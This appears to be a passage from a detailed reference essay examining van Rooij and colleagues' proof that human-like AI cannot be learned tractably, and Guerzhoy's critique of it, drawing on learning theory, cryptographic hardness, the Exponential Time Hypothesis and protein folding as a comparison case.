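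More importantly, the restriction doesn't remove any of the sources on which the proof relies. Hirahara's sources are all samplable by construction, and the diagonal-rook source and the photographs labelled by secret pixels are samplable too. Human behaviour is also samplable, but that doesn't make it hard to learn, since the brightness task is samplable as well.

### Open-ended minds

A second defence appeals to the breadth of human cognition. Van Rooij and colleagues say that people can apply any belief to any new problem and, with pen and paper, can in principle carry out any computation. If so, human behaviour may be as varied as the class of all samplable sources, and a learner that copes with human behaviour would have to cope with every source in that class.

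A person who received a string of Hirahara's encrypted shares could work out the secret bit if she had the keys and enough paper. So a human being could follow all the rules that make learning hard in the proof.

A person who could follow any of a million rules is still a single source of data. Having many possible rules makes the human distribution more varied, but claim A is about many different distributions. Whether that variety makes her behaviour hard to learn depends on whether the learner is given the keys. If the situation includes the keys, the learner needs only one short program, "decrypt the shares with the keys provided", which works for all keys. If the keys are hidden in her desk drawer, the learner may well be unable to predict her answers, as would any other person who hadn't seen the keys.

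Such cases would also have to be common. AI-by-Learning averages over situations, so a learner that fails at decryption but does well at conversation can easily pass. If one human situation in a million involved decrypting shares by hand, failing all of them would lower a program's score by at most one millionth.

The proof does not assume that human cognition is broad. The formal definition never requires D to be domain-general, and the two-label sources in the reduction are about as far from domain-general as a source can be. Breadth is still a plausible reason to expect learning to be difficult, and many cognitive scientists have thought so for decades, but showing that open-endedness makes learning intractable would require a different argument.

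The paper's case against building a mind piece by piece has the same gap. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even if engineers could tractably model individual capacities, they couldn't tractably combine the models, since otherwise they would have a tractable way of modelling all of cognition, "which is an intractable problem". This is a contradiction only if modelling *human* cognition is intractable, so the argument assumes claim B and can't support it.

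### An engineer who doesn't know D

A more convincing defence of the proof starts from the fact that Dr. Ingenia doesn't know the distribution her samples come from. If she did, she wouldn't need to learn it. One method prints P, but she can't use it because she can't tell it apart from the methods that print something else. So it seems that she can rely on a method only if it works regardless of the source. The paper's appendix states this condition, and on this view the condition reflects her situation rather than a confusion between two meanings of D.

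This explains why the theorem should cover a family of distributions, but not why that family should contain every samplable distribution. There is a great deal Dr. Ingenia doesn't know, but she does know that her data come from people. They speak languages with recurring words, what they say depends on what they have just heard, and they don't usually answer questions by decrypting strings. If a method fails on sources with none of these properties, that needn't worry her.

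A claim that fitted her predicament would sit between A and B.

> **Claim C:** For every efficient learner M, there is a distribution that is consistent with everything we know about human behaviour and on which M fails.

The Ingenia theorem doesn't establish claim C, because its proof relies on sources that nobody could mistake for people. Proving claim C would require a mathematical description of what we know about human behaviour, which is one of Guerzhoy's conditions for repairing the proof. Such a result would be important because, if claim C were true, nobody could guarantee in advance that a given method would learn to behave like a human.

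Even if claim C were true, a method could work without anyone having proved beforehand that it would. Dr. Ingenia can discover that it works by testing its programs on new samples, and she doesn't need to know D to do this. The procedure in the proof tests M's programs the same way. Krizhevsky and his colleagues had no theorem showing that their network would learn to classify photographs, and they found out by trying it.

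The difference between working and being guaranteed to work also matters to the paper's argument about inevitability. Van Rooij and colleagues treat building human-like AI as a search through a space of possible systems. They argue that anyone who says this search is "bound to succeed in practice" must have a tractable procedure that provably finds a human-like system if one exists. Since the Ingenia theorem rules out any such procedure, they regard the claim that AGI is inevitable as a logical contradiction.

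The argument works against anyone who believes that machine learning will eventually reproduce *any* source of data, given enough samples and a tractable amount of computing, because claim A contradicts that belief. But people can expect AGI for other reasons, for example because learning methods have kept getting better at predicting human data in particular. This is inductive evidence, the kind that supports most predictions about technology. It may be misleading, but it counts as evidence without a proof, and claim A doesn't contradict it.

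Guerzhoy agrees with the authors that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. But the paper's abstract asserts that AGI can't happen, which is much harder to show.

### The exchange so far

As of early December 2026, van Rooij and her co-authors do not appear to have published a reply to Guerzhoy's critique, and no scholar outside the dispute seems to have assessed it. The replies considered here are therefore based on the 2024 paper, and its authors may have better ones.

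In his later survey of arguments for scepticism about language models, Guerzhoy credits the paper with proving that, under standard assumptions, some efficiently samplable functions are unlearnable for systems like language models. He also praises the decision to formalise the argument, because this made it possible to locate the step that fails. The result he accepts is essentially claim A, so the two sides agree on what the mathematics establishes when D may be any samplable source.

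There have also been informal reactions outside the journals. The Hacker News commenter who objected to the words "any set of behaviours" had noticed the same problem in 2024. *AI and ML*, a message to the Humanist Discussion Group, a scholarly mailing list, drew attention to the paper. Its writer, who admitted to not being especially at home in complexity theory, could find no fault in the proof. This is compatible with Guerzhoy's objection, because a reader can find every step of the reduction correct and still miss that it never requires the source of the data to be human.

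## Could a stronger proof be built?

Guerzhoy thinks it is conceptually possible to reduce a known hard problem to learning from genuine human data, though the attempt would fail if that kind of learning is not NP-hard. He describes several obstacles and doesn't claim that anyone can overcome them.

A repaired proof would need a stricter standard than beating chance by a non-negligible margin, such as behaving appropriately in 90 per cent of situations. On real human data, a program that only says "I don't know" already beats chance by such a margin, so no correct proof can show that doing so is intractable. The proof would also need to cover a family of data sources, because for any single source some method has the answer built in. Someone would have to describe a set of possible people, one for each instance of a hard problem, and show that a learner that could cope with all of them would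 solve that problem.

### Describing people mathematically

A reduction to a problem about D needs a mathematical definition of D, although Guerzhoy allows that it might be possible to check such a reduction empirically instead. The definition can't be a complete one written as an efficient program, because Dr. Ingenia could return that program as the answer. The proof therefore has to list some properties of human behaviour and establish claim C for the sources that have them.

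Statistical properties are the easiest to list, but they don't exclude hard sources. Suppose real people greet each other with "hi" or "hello" equally often and without any pattern, while imaginary people choose by applying a pseudorandom function to the situation. Such a function is a rule with a secret key, and no efficient method can tell its outputs apart from coin tosses. Because the situation includes the whole conversation so far, it almost never repeats, and no efficient test could distinguish the imaginary people from the real ones. A short program that contains the key predicts every imaginary person's greeting, but no efficient learner can predict noticeably more than half of them. If half of all behaviour consisted of choices like this, the learner's programs would be right at most about 75 per cent of the time and would miss the 90 per cent standard.

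This would be a real theorem about sources that look human, under a standard cryptographic assumption, but it would show very little, because the learner fails to predict a choice of greeting that the person's own friends couldn't predict either. A program that chose its greetings by tossing a coin would be just as human-like.

A stronger proof could exclude the imaginary people by adding the fact that nobody computes a cryptographic function while saying hello. But this would require a mathematical account of how people produce their behaviour. Guerzhoy writes in his later survey that sceptical arguments about language models are far from proof, and that one of the usual reasons is that the relevant cognitive science is undeveloped.

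Another option is to prove that human behaviour is close to arbitrary after all. Guerzhoy says such a proof would be highly interesting, but that the 2024 paper doesn't contain one. Samplability doesn't even make ungrammatical sentences unlikely. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that printed English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, whereas random letters carry 4.7. By that estimate, only about one in 2³⁷⁰ strings of 100 letters could pass for English.

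That still leaves about 2¹⁰⁰ strings, enough for an arbitrary rule. Situations can be highly structured even when the responses to them are not, so the proof would have to be about the responses. If it succeeded, it would give van Rooij and her colleagues the hardness result about people that they wanted. Such a proof would be difficult because people constantly predict one another's responses, and they couldn't hold a conversation otherwise.

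### People who can carry out any algorithm

Van Rooij and colleagues hold that people can, in principle, compute any computable function with pen and paper. If so, some human behaviour consists of the inputs and outputs of arbitrary algorithms, and some of those algorithms are unlearnable.

People who have the keys can decrypt Hirahara's shares by hand, so for every logical formula there is a possible clerk whose answers form the matching source. Therefore, if NP is not contained in BPP, no efficient learner bound by the size limit can succeed with every possible clerk. This is in a sense a theorem about human beings, but nobody has ever given a person the instructions these clerks would follow.

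A defender could look for simpler real-life examples, and Guerzhoy considers the one-time pad. In this method of encryption, the sender adds a secret string of random bits to the message, with 1 + 1 = 0, and never uses that string again. With the message 1011 and the pad 0110, the encrypted text is 1101. If the sender reused the pad, anyone who had one message and its encryption could work out the pad, since 1011 + 1101 = 0110. Because the pad is new each time, no learner can use old examples to predict the next encrypted text better than chance, however much data and time it has.

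Guerzhoy replies that it is obviously impossible to learn this when the training data leave out the pad, and that the problem is neither natural nor interesting. The problem also doesn't help the proof, because a learner can be human-like whether or not the situation includes the pad. If the situation contains only the message, the person might write any string of the right length. A program that makes up its own pad therefore behaves exactly as the person does, and no judge without the pad could tell them apart. If the situation includes the pad, the rule is addition, which a learner can pick up from a handful of samples.

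Guerzhoy also mentions cryptographic hash functions. A hash function is a public recipe that turns any text into a short, random-looking string, and it is designed to make recovering the text from the string infeasible. People can follow such a recipe by hand. In 2014 the engineer Ken Shirriff worked through one round of SHA-256, a widely used hash function, in just under 17 minutes. All 64 rounds would have taken him about 18 hours.

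A learner that saw only texts and their hashes, without knowing the recipe, would almost certainly never find it. But the recipe is public, and Guerzhoy replies that the data may include it. If people execute only algorithms that are known or close to known ones, and the data contain Python code for all of them, then learning is very likely tractable. Suppose there are a million candidate programs, and each wrong one matches a given output bit half the time. After checking 40 such bits, the chance that any wrong program matches all of them is about one in a million. Guerzhoy acknowledges that no Python code produces human-like behaviour in general, and his claim covers only the algorithms that people knowingly carry out.

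One could also reverse the example. Someone thinks of a new password and computes its hash, and the learner sees the hash as the situation and the password as the behaviour. Knowing the recipe doesn't help the learner recover the password, but no efficient program can recover it either, so the guarantee that a suitable program exists no longer holds. The person answers correctly only because she remembers the password, which the description of the situation leaves out.

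Guerzhoy's other reply is that people have little working memory, so they need paper for any long calculation, and the paper shows the steps. Suppose a clerk adds up the bits at 30 secret positions in a string of 1,000 to find whether the total is odd or even, and miscopies one final answer in ten. Finding the positions from the final answers alone is the noisy odd-or-even problem that cryptographers rely on. Now suppose the clerk also writes down the running total after each position. Each change in the total shows the value of the bit just added. After 30 strings, the chance that any of the 30 steps still matches more than one position is only about one in 36,000.

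A secret key that someone has memorised wouldn't appear in recorded steps or published code, but other people couldn't predict that person's answers either. Guerzhoy therefore asks the defender to show that the unlearnable part of the data is interesting in itself. Recognising a face or seeing why a joke is funny would qualify. People do these things without writing anything down, and nobody can state the rules they follow, so the pen-and-paper argument, which is about calculations with written steps, doesn't apply to them.

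### Ruling out every inductive bias

Every learning method has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some rules over others that fit the same data. The Ingenia theorem doesn't depend on any particular bias, because for each efficient learner there is some source it fails to learn. A proof about people would have to account for particular biases, since one learner's bias might happen to suit human behaviour.

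The No Free Lunch theorems imply that, averaged over all possible rules, every learner does equally well on inputs it hasn't seen, which can seem to rule out all biases at once. For example, in the four samples near the start of this reference, the three-digit strings 101 and 000 have label 0, and 011 and 110 have label 1. The sixteen rules that fit these samples form eight pairs in which the two rules differ only in their label for 010. Any prediction for 010 is right for one rule in each pair and wrong for the other. The same holds for the other three unseen strings, so on average every learner gets two of the four right.

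Now suppose the true rule depends on only one digit. "Copy the second digit" is the only such rule that fits the samples. A learner with a bias towards one-digit rules will choose it and get all four unseen strings right. The same learner still averages two out of four over all sixteen rules, because it does worse on the other fifteen.

AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, notes that some people have used these theorems to argue that general intelligence is impossible, but responds that the theorems hold only over the entire set of theoretically possible sequences. *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization*, a set of lecture notes, similarly argues that AGI would have to perform well on the problems agents meet in the real world, which are a small and unusual selection of possible problems.

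There are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ possible rules for labelling 20-bit strings with 0 or 1, and programs of up to 1,000 bits can express fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ of them. The No Free Lunch theorems average over all these rules, almost none of which have a short program. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that human behaviour comes from a program, and once that program's length is limited, a modest number of samples is enough to determine a good rule. The No Free Lunch theorems give no bound on how long it takes to find that rule.

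Guerzhoy's example of a useful bias is the convolutional neural network, which checks every position in an image for the same small patterns. This suits photographs because an edge or an eye looks much the same wherever it appears. He grants that we may never find a comparably good bias for AGI, but knows of no proof that finding one is mathematically impossible. He also traces the question back to David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Whether induction works depends on what the universe happens to be like, so anyone who argues that it must fail in this case needs evidence about the universe.

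If computationalism is true, some bias suits people, even if it is only the bias of a method that always prints P. A defender would have to show that engineers cannot *find* a suitable bias. Even this looks difficult to prove, because children learn to behave like the people around them within a few years, and if cognition is computation, they do it by computing. Children have the advantage of asking questions, receiving feedback and starting with brains that evolution has shaped. But what evolution gave them is itself a bias, so children are evidence that a suitable bias exists, though not that anyone can build it into a machine.

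### Removing the size limit

The other repair would remove the size limit K, on which the hardness of Hirahara's sources depends, by showing that improper learning is NP-hard.

People sometimes assume that an NP-hardness result for learning already exists. A reader of *The subset parity learning problem* objected to a claim that standard complexity assumptions make it impossible to learn a secret circuit from its inputs and outputs, pointing out that the claim presupposes such a result.

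Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao explained in 2008 why such a result is difficult to prove. Their argument concerns one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse for typical outputs. Nearly all cryptography depends on them, but nobody has proved that they exist, even assuming that NP contains problems that are hard on average.

Suppose a reduction turns logical formulas into sources and uses a learner's programs to decide whether the formulas are satisfiable. If such a reduction exists and problems in NP are hard on average, then one-way functions must exist. Without one-way functions, any efficient process could be reversed in typical cases. Given a string from one of the sources, one could find random bits that would have produced it, run the source again on those bits and read off the label. This would give an efficient program that predicts the labels about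 as well as possible. The reduction could use that program in place of the learner, so typical formulas would be easy to decide, which contradicts the assumption that problems in NP are hard on average.

The program in this argument is long because it contains both the source and the method for reversing it. Hirahara's theorem avoids the barrier by using a size limit tight enough to exclude that program. A proof about improper learning could not avoid it this way, and would also settle a central question in cryptography.

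How serious the barrier is depends on the kind of reduction. Hirahara summarises the 2008 paper as showing that a reduction cannot work if it fixes all its questions to the learner in advance, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which few theorists expect. Goldberg and Kabanets (2025), in *Witness Encryption and NP-hardness of Learning*, treat the barrier more as a challenge. The implication about one-way functions assumes that a single reduction works no matter how much longer than necessary the learner's program is. Using a different reduction for each limit on the extra length would avoid the implication. Goldberg and Kabanets also strengthen the implication, so that a reduction of the original kind would give one-way functions secure for infinitely many input lengths, assuming only that NP is not contained in BPP.

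Their paper proves three hardness results without extra assumptions, and the most modest is probably the most useful to van Rooij and colleagues. It shows that learning logical circuits is NP-hard even if the learner's circuit may be larger than the best one by a factor like the one in Hirahara's theorem for programs. This helps with the mismatch between programs and circuits in the 2024 proof, but the size limit remains.

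The other two results concern improper learning. In one, the learner, the circuits it returns and everything else involved can consult a random table. In the other, the learner returns RAM programs, which can jump to any position in their input without reading the rest. In this second result, each sample contains a long random table and an ordinary string. It is NP-hard to tell whether a small, fast program predicts every label or no program does better than chance, even one that is larger and slower by any chosen power.

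This result is not enough for the Ingenia theorem, because it applies only when the table is so long that the programs don't have time to read all of it. A program for AI-by-Learning may read the whole situation many times over, so the result doesn't cover it. The question remains open for ordinary circuits of any polynomial size.

### Locking a bit with a puzzle

Goldberg and Kabanets also show that witness encryption would be enough to settle the question. In witness encryption, the sender locks a message with a puzzle instead of a key. Anyone with a solution can read the message, but nobody can read it if the puzzle has no solution.

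A logical formula can be turned into a source of data. For each sample, a coin toss picks a secret bit, the formula is used to lock it, and the locked bit is published with the secret as its label. If the formula is "(x or y) and not x", a program that contains the solution "x false, y true" can unlock every bit and so predict every label. The formula "x and not x" has no solution, and no circuit of polynomial size predicts its labels noticeably better than a coin toss. These are the two cases of Perfect-vs-Chance, without the tight size limit. Neither Gaussian elimination nor more memory helps.

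If witness encryption exists, improper learning is NP-hard. Goldberg and Kabanets prove the converse for a restricted kind of reduction, and they take their results as evidence that improper learning is probably NP-hard. Witness encryption would follow from indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that no efficient method can tell which of two equally long programs with the same behaviour was the original. Most cryptographers expect such obfuscation to be possible.

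*Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions* (Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets, 2026) extends the result to sources in which every possible string can occur, not just a small, peculiar set. The result also holds when much larger circuits are allowed. In the bad case, even circuits of nearly exponential size do no better than chance. But the proof assumes a strong form of obfuscation and the conjecture that no system for proving logical truths has proofs about as short as those of every other system. It also shows only that a suitable reduction exists, not how to write it down.

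As of June 2026, they considered an unconditional proof "currently out of reach". Such judgements may not last long now that AI systems produce proofs. In the same month, Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) discussed whether AI systems would change what is known about P versus NP.

Hirahara and Nanashima (2026), in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, ask how far one can loosen the size limit before NP-hardness no longer holds. They study the task of estimating the length of the shortest good program in agnostic learning, where even the best program may make some mistakes. Their answer depends on ℓ, the number of bits of advice a sampler needs for each sample. For example, if the labels come from a completely random rule, ℓ is 1. The rule takes an enormous number of bits to write down, but the sampler can pick a string at random and needs to be told only its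 label.

Estimating the length to within a factor slightly below ℓ is NP-hard. Once the factor exceeds a fixed multiple of ℓ, the problem is hard on average exactly when one-way functions exist, and this holds for factors up to any fixed power of n. So loosening the limit, as an engineer with plenty of memory could, doesn't necessarily make learning easy, but the hardness then depends on the existence of one-way functions rather than on NP-hardness.

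### Hardness from secret keys

Valiant's 1984 observation holds without any limit on the size of the learner's program. If a pseudorandom function with a secret key labels the strings, a short program that contains the key is always right. If a learner's program did noticeably better than chance, one could use it to tell the labels from coin tosses, which by definition no efficient method can do.

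This argument is also stronger than a worst-case result, because each efficient learner fails for nearly every key. It needs a stronger assumption, but the existence of one-way functions is enough, and banks and governments already rely on that. It is the better argument for the claim that some simple rules are practically unlearnable.

But it gets no closer to human data. The sources are locked bits or keyed functions, which cryptographers design to have no exploitable pattern. To apply the argument to people, someone would have to show that some ordinary human ability behaves like a function with a secret key. People are rather bad at being unpredictable, even when they try. In the 1950s, Shannon and his colleague David Hagelbarger each built a simple machine at Bell Labs that guessed which of two options a player would choose next, and both machines won more than half the time.

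## Does NP-hardness limit learning at human scale?

Even if someone did prove that learning from human behaviour is NP-hard, an engineer couldn't tell from that alone how long learning takes for situations as long as the ones people face. NP-hardness describes how the work grows as the length of the situation, n, increases without limit.

### From NP-hardness to "astronomical" resources

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that AI-by-Learning may be solvable in practice for "trivially simple situations", where n is small. They associate medium to large n with real-world complexity, and write that any attempt at that scale will "necessarily consume an *astronomical* amount of resources". In Radboud University's press release, Guest said that there would never be enough computing power to create AGI by machine learning, because natural resources would run out long before anyone got close.

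These statements rely on exponential growth, which people are bad at estimating. The paper cites 1979 experiments by the psychologists Wagenaar and Timmers about duckweed spreading over a pond. If the duckweed doubles its area every day and fills the pond on day 30, it covers half the pond on day 29 but less than a thousandth on day 20. If the work of learning doubled with every extra bit needed to describe a situation, faster hardware would barely help.

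But the theorem shows only that, if NP is not contained in BPP, the running time of any successful learner must eventually exceed every fixed power of n, not that it doubles with every bit. Many functions grow this way, and they can differ enormously at a given n. The table compares three of them with n¹⁰, which counts as tractable. In the last row, n is the length of the forty-turn conversation mentioned earlier.

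| n | 2ⁿ | 2^√n | 1.0001ⁿ | n¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10³⁰ | 1,024 | 1.01 | 10²⁰ |
| 1,000 | 10³⁰¹ | 3 billion | 1.1 | 10³⁰ |
| 10,000 | 10³⁰¹⁰ | 10³⁰ | 2.7 | 10⁴⁰ |
| 190,000 | 10⁵⁷¹⁹⁶ | 10¹³¹ | 180 million | 10⁵³ |

A method that takes 2ⁿ steps is infeasible in every row. One that takes 1.0001ⁿ steps is also exponential, but at a billion steps a second it could handle the whole conversation in a fifth of a second. The tractable method is slower than this exponential one until n reaches about 1.4 million.

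A problem can be NP-hard and still be easy at every length that will ever matter. Suppose a method stored the answers to all instances of up to a billion bits and searched exhaustively beyond that. The problem would remain NP-hard, because a finite list of answers doesn't change how difficulty grows as length increases without limit. Nobody could compile such a list, but the example shows that justifying the word "necessarily" requires an argument about particular lengths, which a proof of NP-hardness doesn't supply.

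If program size is limited, the number of samples needed grows only in proportion to the limit, as the earlier calculation for 1,000-bit programs showed. About a billion samples are therefore enough for a network with ten million parameters. Guerzhoy instead takes the paper to imply that language models need exponentially many, as n-gram models do. An n-gram model predicts the next word by counting which words have followed the last few, so it needs data on each sequence that might come up. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10¹⁶ possible sequences of four words.

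### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

To conclude that a problem takes exponential time, theorists usually assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed around 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which each clause has at most three variables. According to the hypothesis, there is a constant c above zero such that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables, once n is large enough. Because the Ingenia theorem covers learners that use chance, the argument would need a version of the hypothesis that also covers randomised methods.

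The hypothesis doesn't include a value for c. If c were 0.00014, the lower limit would be roughly the 1.0001ⁿ in the table. The best known methods are much slower than that but much faster than 2ⁿ. In 2011 Timon Hertli showed that a randomised method solves 3-SAT in about 1.308ⁿ steps. If we ignore smaller factors, that method would take about eight minutes on a formula with 100 variables at a billion steps a second, whereas trying every combination would take 40 trillion years.

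Reductions weaken the conclusion further, because they usually make the input longer. If a reduction turns a formula with v variables into a learning problem whose strings have v² bits, a 24,000-bit page of text corresponds to a formula with about 155 variables. If the strings have v³ bits, the page corresponds to about 29 variables, and if they have v⁴ bits, to only about 12. A computer can try all 4,096 combinations of values for 12 variables in an instant.

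Hirahara's construction produces output much longer than its input. In the earlier example with 1,000-bit keys, each person's encrypted share was 2,002 bits long, so a string as long as a page of text can hold the shares of 11 people. Those people form only 2,047 possible groups, and Gaussian elimination can test whether each group can recover the secret. Shorter keys would leave room for more people, but the keys must be long enough for the proof's argument about incompressible information to work.

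None of this shows that learning is easy at 24,000 bits. A problem can be very hard even when the proven lower limit on its difficulty is weak, and there may be harder sources of that length than the ones Hirahara builds. But an estimate of the difficulty at a particular length has to come from something other than NP-hardness. Cryptographers need such an estimate when they choose the length of a key, and they get it by working out roughly how long the best known attacks would take.

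### Why long situations favour the authors

The authors can reply that human situations are very long. In the press release, van Rooij pointed out that people in a conversation may draw on something they heard fifteen minutes ago, a year ago or half a lifetime ago. If someone hears 15,000 words a day for 80 years, a transcript comes to roughly 20 billion bits, not counting anything they saw. At that length even 1.0001ⁿ is far beyond any computer, since it already exceeds 10⁴³ when n is a million.

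AI companies also promise scaling, so an argument about growth is a fair response to them. In *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2018) explain that a theory of a mental capacity may work for the small, controlled tasks psychologists study but be intractable in everyday life, where it would need impossible amounts of computation. An engineer whose program does well on short tests should have the same worry, and a proof of NP-hardness is the standard reason for it.

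In practice, though, length is a poor guide to difficulty. Engineers check chip designs with satisfiability solvers, which routinely handle formulas with millions of variables because these formulas contain regularities that the solvers exploit. The same solvers can fail on random formulas with fewer than a thousand variables. The description of a situation can also get longer without making the problem harder. Adding the colour of everyone's shoes to the description of a street encounter increases n, but the rule for when to say hello stays the same.

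Guerzhoy names the difference between worst-case and average-case complexity as one of the two usual reasons why sceptical arguments about language models fall short of proof. A company needs to know how long learning takes on the data it has. A worst-case result sets no lower limit on that time, however large n is.

### Errors in exponentially many situations

Van Rooij and colleagues also write that AI systems, however much they improve, will be "off by light-years, wrong in exponentially many situations". But a system can be wrong in exponentially many situations and still have a tiny error rate, like the program in the earlier example that is wrong once in a million situations. It is also unclear whether NP-hardness implies exponentially many errors.

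A similar-sounding theorem follows from 2008 work by Harry Buhrman and John Hitchcock. If the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse, any polynomial-time method for an NP-hard yes-or-no problem must give wrong answers on exponentially many inputs, at infinitely many input lengths n. This applies to the most common kind of NP-hardness. Here "exponentially many" means at least 2 raised to some fixed power of n, and that power may be small. If it were one half, a method could make as few as 2^√n errors. At n = 10,000 that is about 10³⁰ errors among 10³⁰¹⁰ inputs, so someone who tested the method on random inputs would almost certainly never see one.

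More importantly, the inputs in this theorem are instances of the hard problem. An instance of AI-by-Learning is a size limit and a source of data, whereas a situation is an input to the program that the learner returns. Even if the theorem extended to learning problems, it would imply that a fast learner fails on a great many sources. We couldn't infer from it how many situations a program gets wrong after learning from one particular source.

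A learner can make severe errors on a source where it fails. In the two-label problem, failing to meet even the paper's lowest standard means that the learner's programs hardly ever do noticeably better than a coin flip, so they are wrong in about half of all cases. The paper's claim that the errors "cannot be contained to be small" is correct for such a source, but the same learner may make no errors at all on another.

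### Looking for what makes a problem hard

Van Rooij's earlier work uses parameterised complexity, a more refined way to analyse human-sized problems. It measures running time by the input's length n and by a second number, k, which describes some feature of the input. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some method solves it in at most f(k) × nᶜ steps, where f can be any function of k, even an exponential one, and the exponent c doesn't depend on k. Running time can then grow explosively only with k, so if k is small in practice, the problem is manageable even for long inputs.

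Van de Pol and colleagues illustrate this with the travelling salesperson problem, the problem of deciding whether a round trip through a set of cities can stay within a given length. It is NP-hard in general, but if all the cities lie on a circle, the shortest trip follows the circle. If most cities lie on an outer boundary and k lie inside it, the shortest trip still visits the outer cities in order, so one only has to work out where to fit in the inner ones. Vladimir Deineko and colleagues found a method that does this in about 2ᵏ × k² × n steps for n cities. For 1,000 cities with ten inside the boundary, this is about 100 million steps, which take a tenth of a second at a billion steps per second. With 50 inside, the method would take about 89,000 years.

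It is hard to guess which parameter matters. Van de Pol and colleagues expressed theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe, as a task in a formal logic of belief and proved that the task is intractable. They also proved that limiting the depth of nested beliefs, such as "you believe that I believe that you believe", doesn't make it tractable. Many researchers had suspected that the difficulty came from this nesting, and several experiments had found that people do markedly worse from the fourth level on.

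They also warn against discarding a model of cognition because it is NP-hard. The model may be on the right track but too general, covering problems people never solve. In the 2024 paper, van Rooij and colleagues similarly recommend that if a psychological theory turns out to be intractable, researchers look for a small revision that makes it tractable while keeping its central idea. They don't apply this advice to AI-by-Learning, and instead conclude from its intractability that the engineer's project is infeasible.

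They treat the two cases differently because people do reason, plan and talk, so a correct theory of how they do it must describe something feasible, while an engineer's project may not be feasible. But the suspicion that a formal problem is too general applies equally to both, and we can test it by examining what structure the real instances have.

### Which features of human behaviour might be small?

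The existing proof already settles the matter for two parameters, the number of possible behaviours and the size limit K. AI-by-Learning stays hard however few behaviours there are, because the sources in Perfect-vs-Chance have only two labels. The problem is fixed-parameter tractable in K if the programs run quickly, because there are fewer than 2^(K+1) programs to try and testing each takes polynomial time. With a limit of 30 bits, Dr. Ingenia could try all two billion programs, but nobody thinks 30 bits are enough for a mind.

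A more promising candidate is the number of facts that affect a response. A person crossing the street may have thousands of details in view, but only a few bear on whether to say hello. Suppose the situation has 24,000 random bits and, following the rule from the toy instance, people speak if at least two of three particular bits are 1. Each of those three bits is informative on its own, because people speak three-quarters of the time when it is 1 and one-quarter of the time when it is 0. Dr. Ingenia can therefore find all three by checking the 24,000 bits one at a time.

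Now suppose people speak if an odd number of the three bits are 1. No single bit or pair of bits helps her predict this, because people speak half the time whatever the values of those bits. She might have to check every group of three, of which there are 2.3 trillion. With ten relevant bits, there would be about 2 × 10³⁷ groups of ten. If the data were free of noise, she could use Gaussian elimination instead, but on noisy data the running time of every known method has an exponent that grows with the number of relevant bits. Learning can therefore still be hard when only a few facts are relevant, if none of them predicts behaviour on its own.

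Much of human behaviour seems to resemble the first rule. A greeting makes a greeting in return far more likely, whatever else is going on, and a question about the time usually leads to an answer about the time. Guerzhoy has this kind of structure in mind when he points out that a suitable inductive bias can make some functions learnable. But nobody has shown that all of human behaviour is like this. Understanding a joke or following a legal argument may depend on combinations of facts that are individually uninformative. A parameterised analysis of learning from people would have to specify which combinations occur and how large they get, and the 2024 paper doesn't include one.

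### What happened with protein folding

Protein structure prediction shows that the instances found in nature can be much easier than the general problem. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, and biologists wanted to predict the shape from the sequence. A chain with 100 links that could each take three positions would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best one is NP-hard, even in a simplified model that has only two kinds of amino acid and confines the chain to the lines of a three-dimensional grid.

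In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a neural network, entered a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. DeepMind and its partners have since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. These results do not contradict the 1998 proof of NP-hardness.

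AlphaFold 2 learned from the many thousands of protein structures that biologists had already measured, and it compares each new protein with related ones from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together over the course of evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. This information is absent from the NP-hard problem, which is to find the best shape of an arbitrary chain given only its sequence and a rule for scoring shapes. AlphaFold 2 partly exploited regularities in particular instances and partly avoided the need to solve the problem at all, which are two of the ways of dealing with a hard problem that *10 quick takes about AGI* lists.

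Approximation is also on that list, but it wouldn't help with AI-by-Learning in general, because the Ingenia theorem covers learners that are only slightly better than chance. Exploiting regularities in the data can help, but only for sources that have them, just as AlphaFold 2 doesn't work for most possible amino-acid chains.

Biologists had good reason to expect natural proteins to be easier to fold than the worst cases. Many fold within milliseconds or seconds, and evolution would have removed any that took astronomical time, because they would be useless to a cell. Predicting a protein's shape was also a smaller and better-defined task than Dr. Ingenia's. A chain of 400 amino acids takes about 1,700 bits to write down, a fourteenth of a page of text, and researchers can compare a predicted shape with a measured one. A conversation is much longer and has many acceptable continuations.

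## Can minds be computations that machine learning cannot reach?

Van Rooij and colleagues grant that a mind may be a fast computation, but deny that engineers can find its program by learning from data. In the same way, a protein can fold within seconds even if nobody can predict its shape.

Many early AI researchers assumed that if thinking is computation, people could program computers to think. In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman described their field's working hypothesis that thinking is information processing, that science can explain it, and that programmers can then make computers do it. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that thinking is information processing but say it doesn't follow that programmers can make computers think. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too, to illustrate that something possible in principle may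 not be achievable in practice.

### Quick to run, slow to find

The tractable cognition thesis, which van Rooij defended in 2008, explains why running a mind should be feasible. As van de Pol and colleagues put it, people have limited resources and must respond in a realistic time. A theory that implies choosing a reply takes millions of years must therefore be wrong. The strict version of the thesis holds that every human capacity runs in polynomial time. Van Rooij worried that this would exclude good theories, so she proposed a looser version that requires only fixed-parameter tractability, with a parameter that stays small in practice. Both versions can only rule theories out, because a computation can be fast without being one that people perform.

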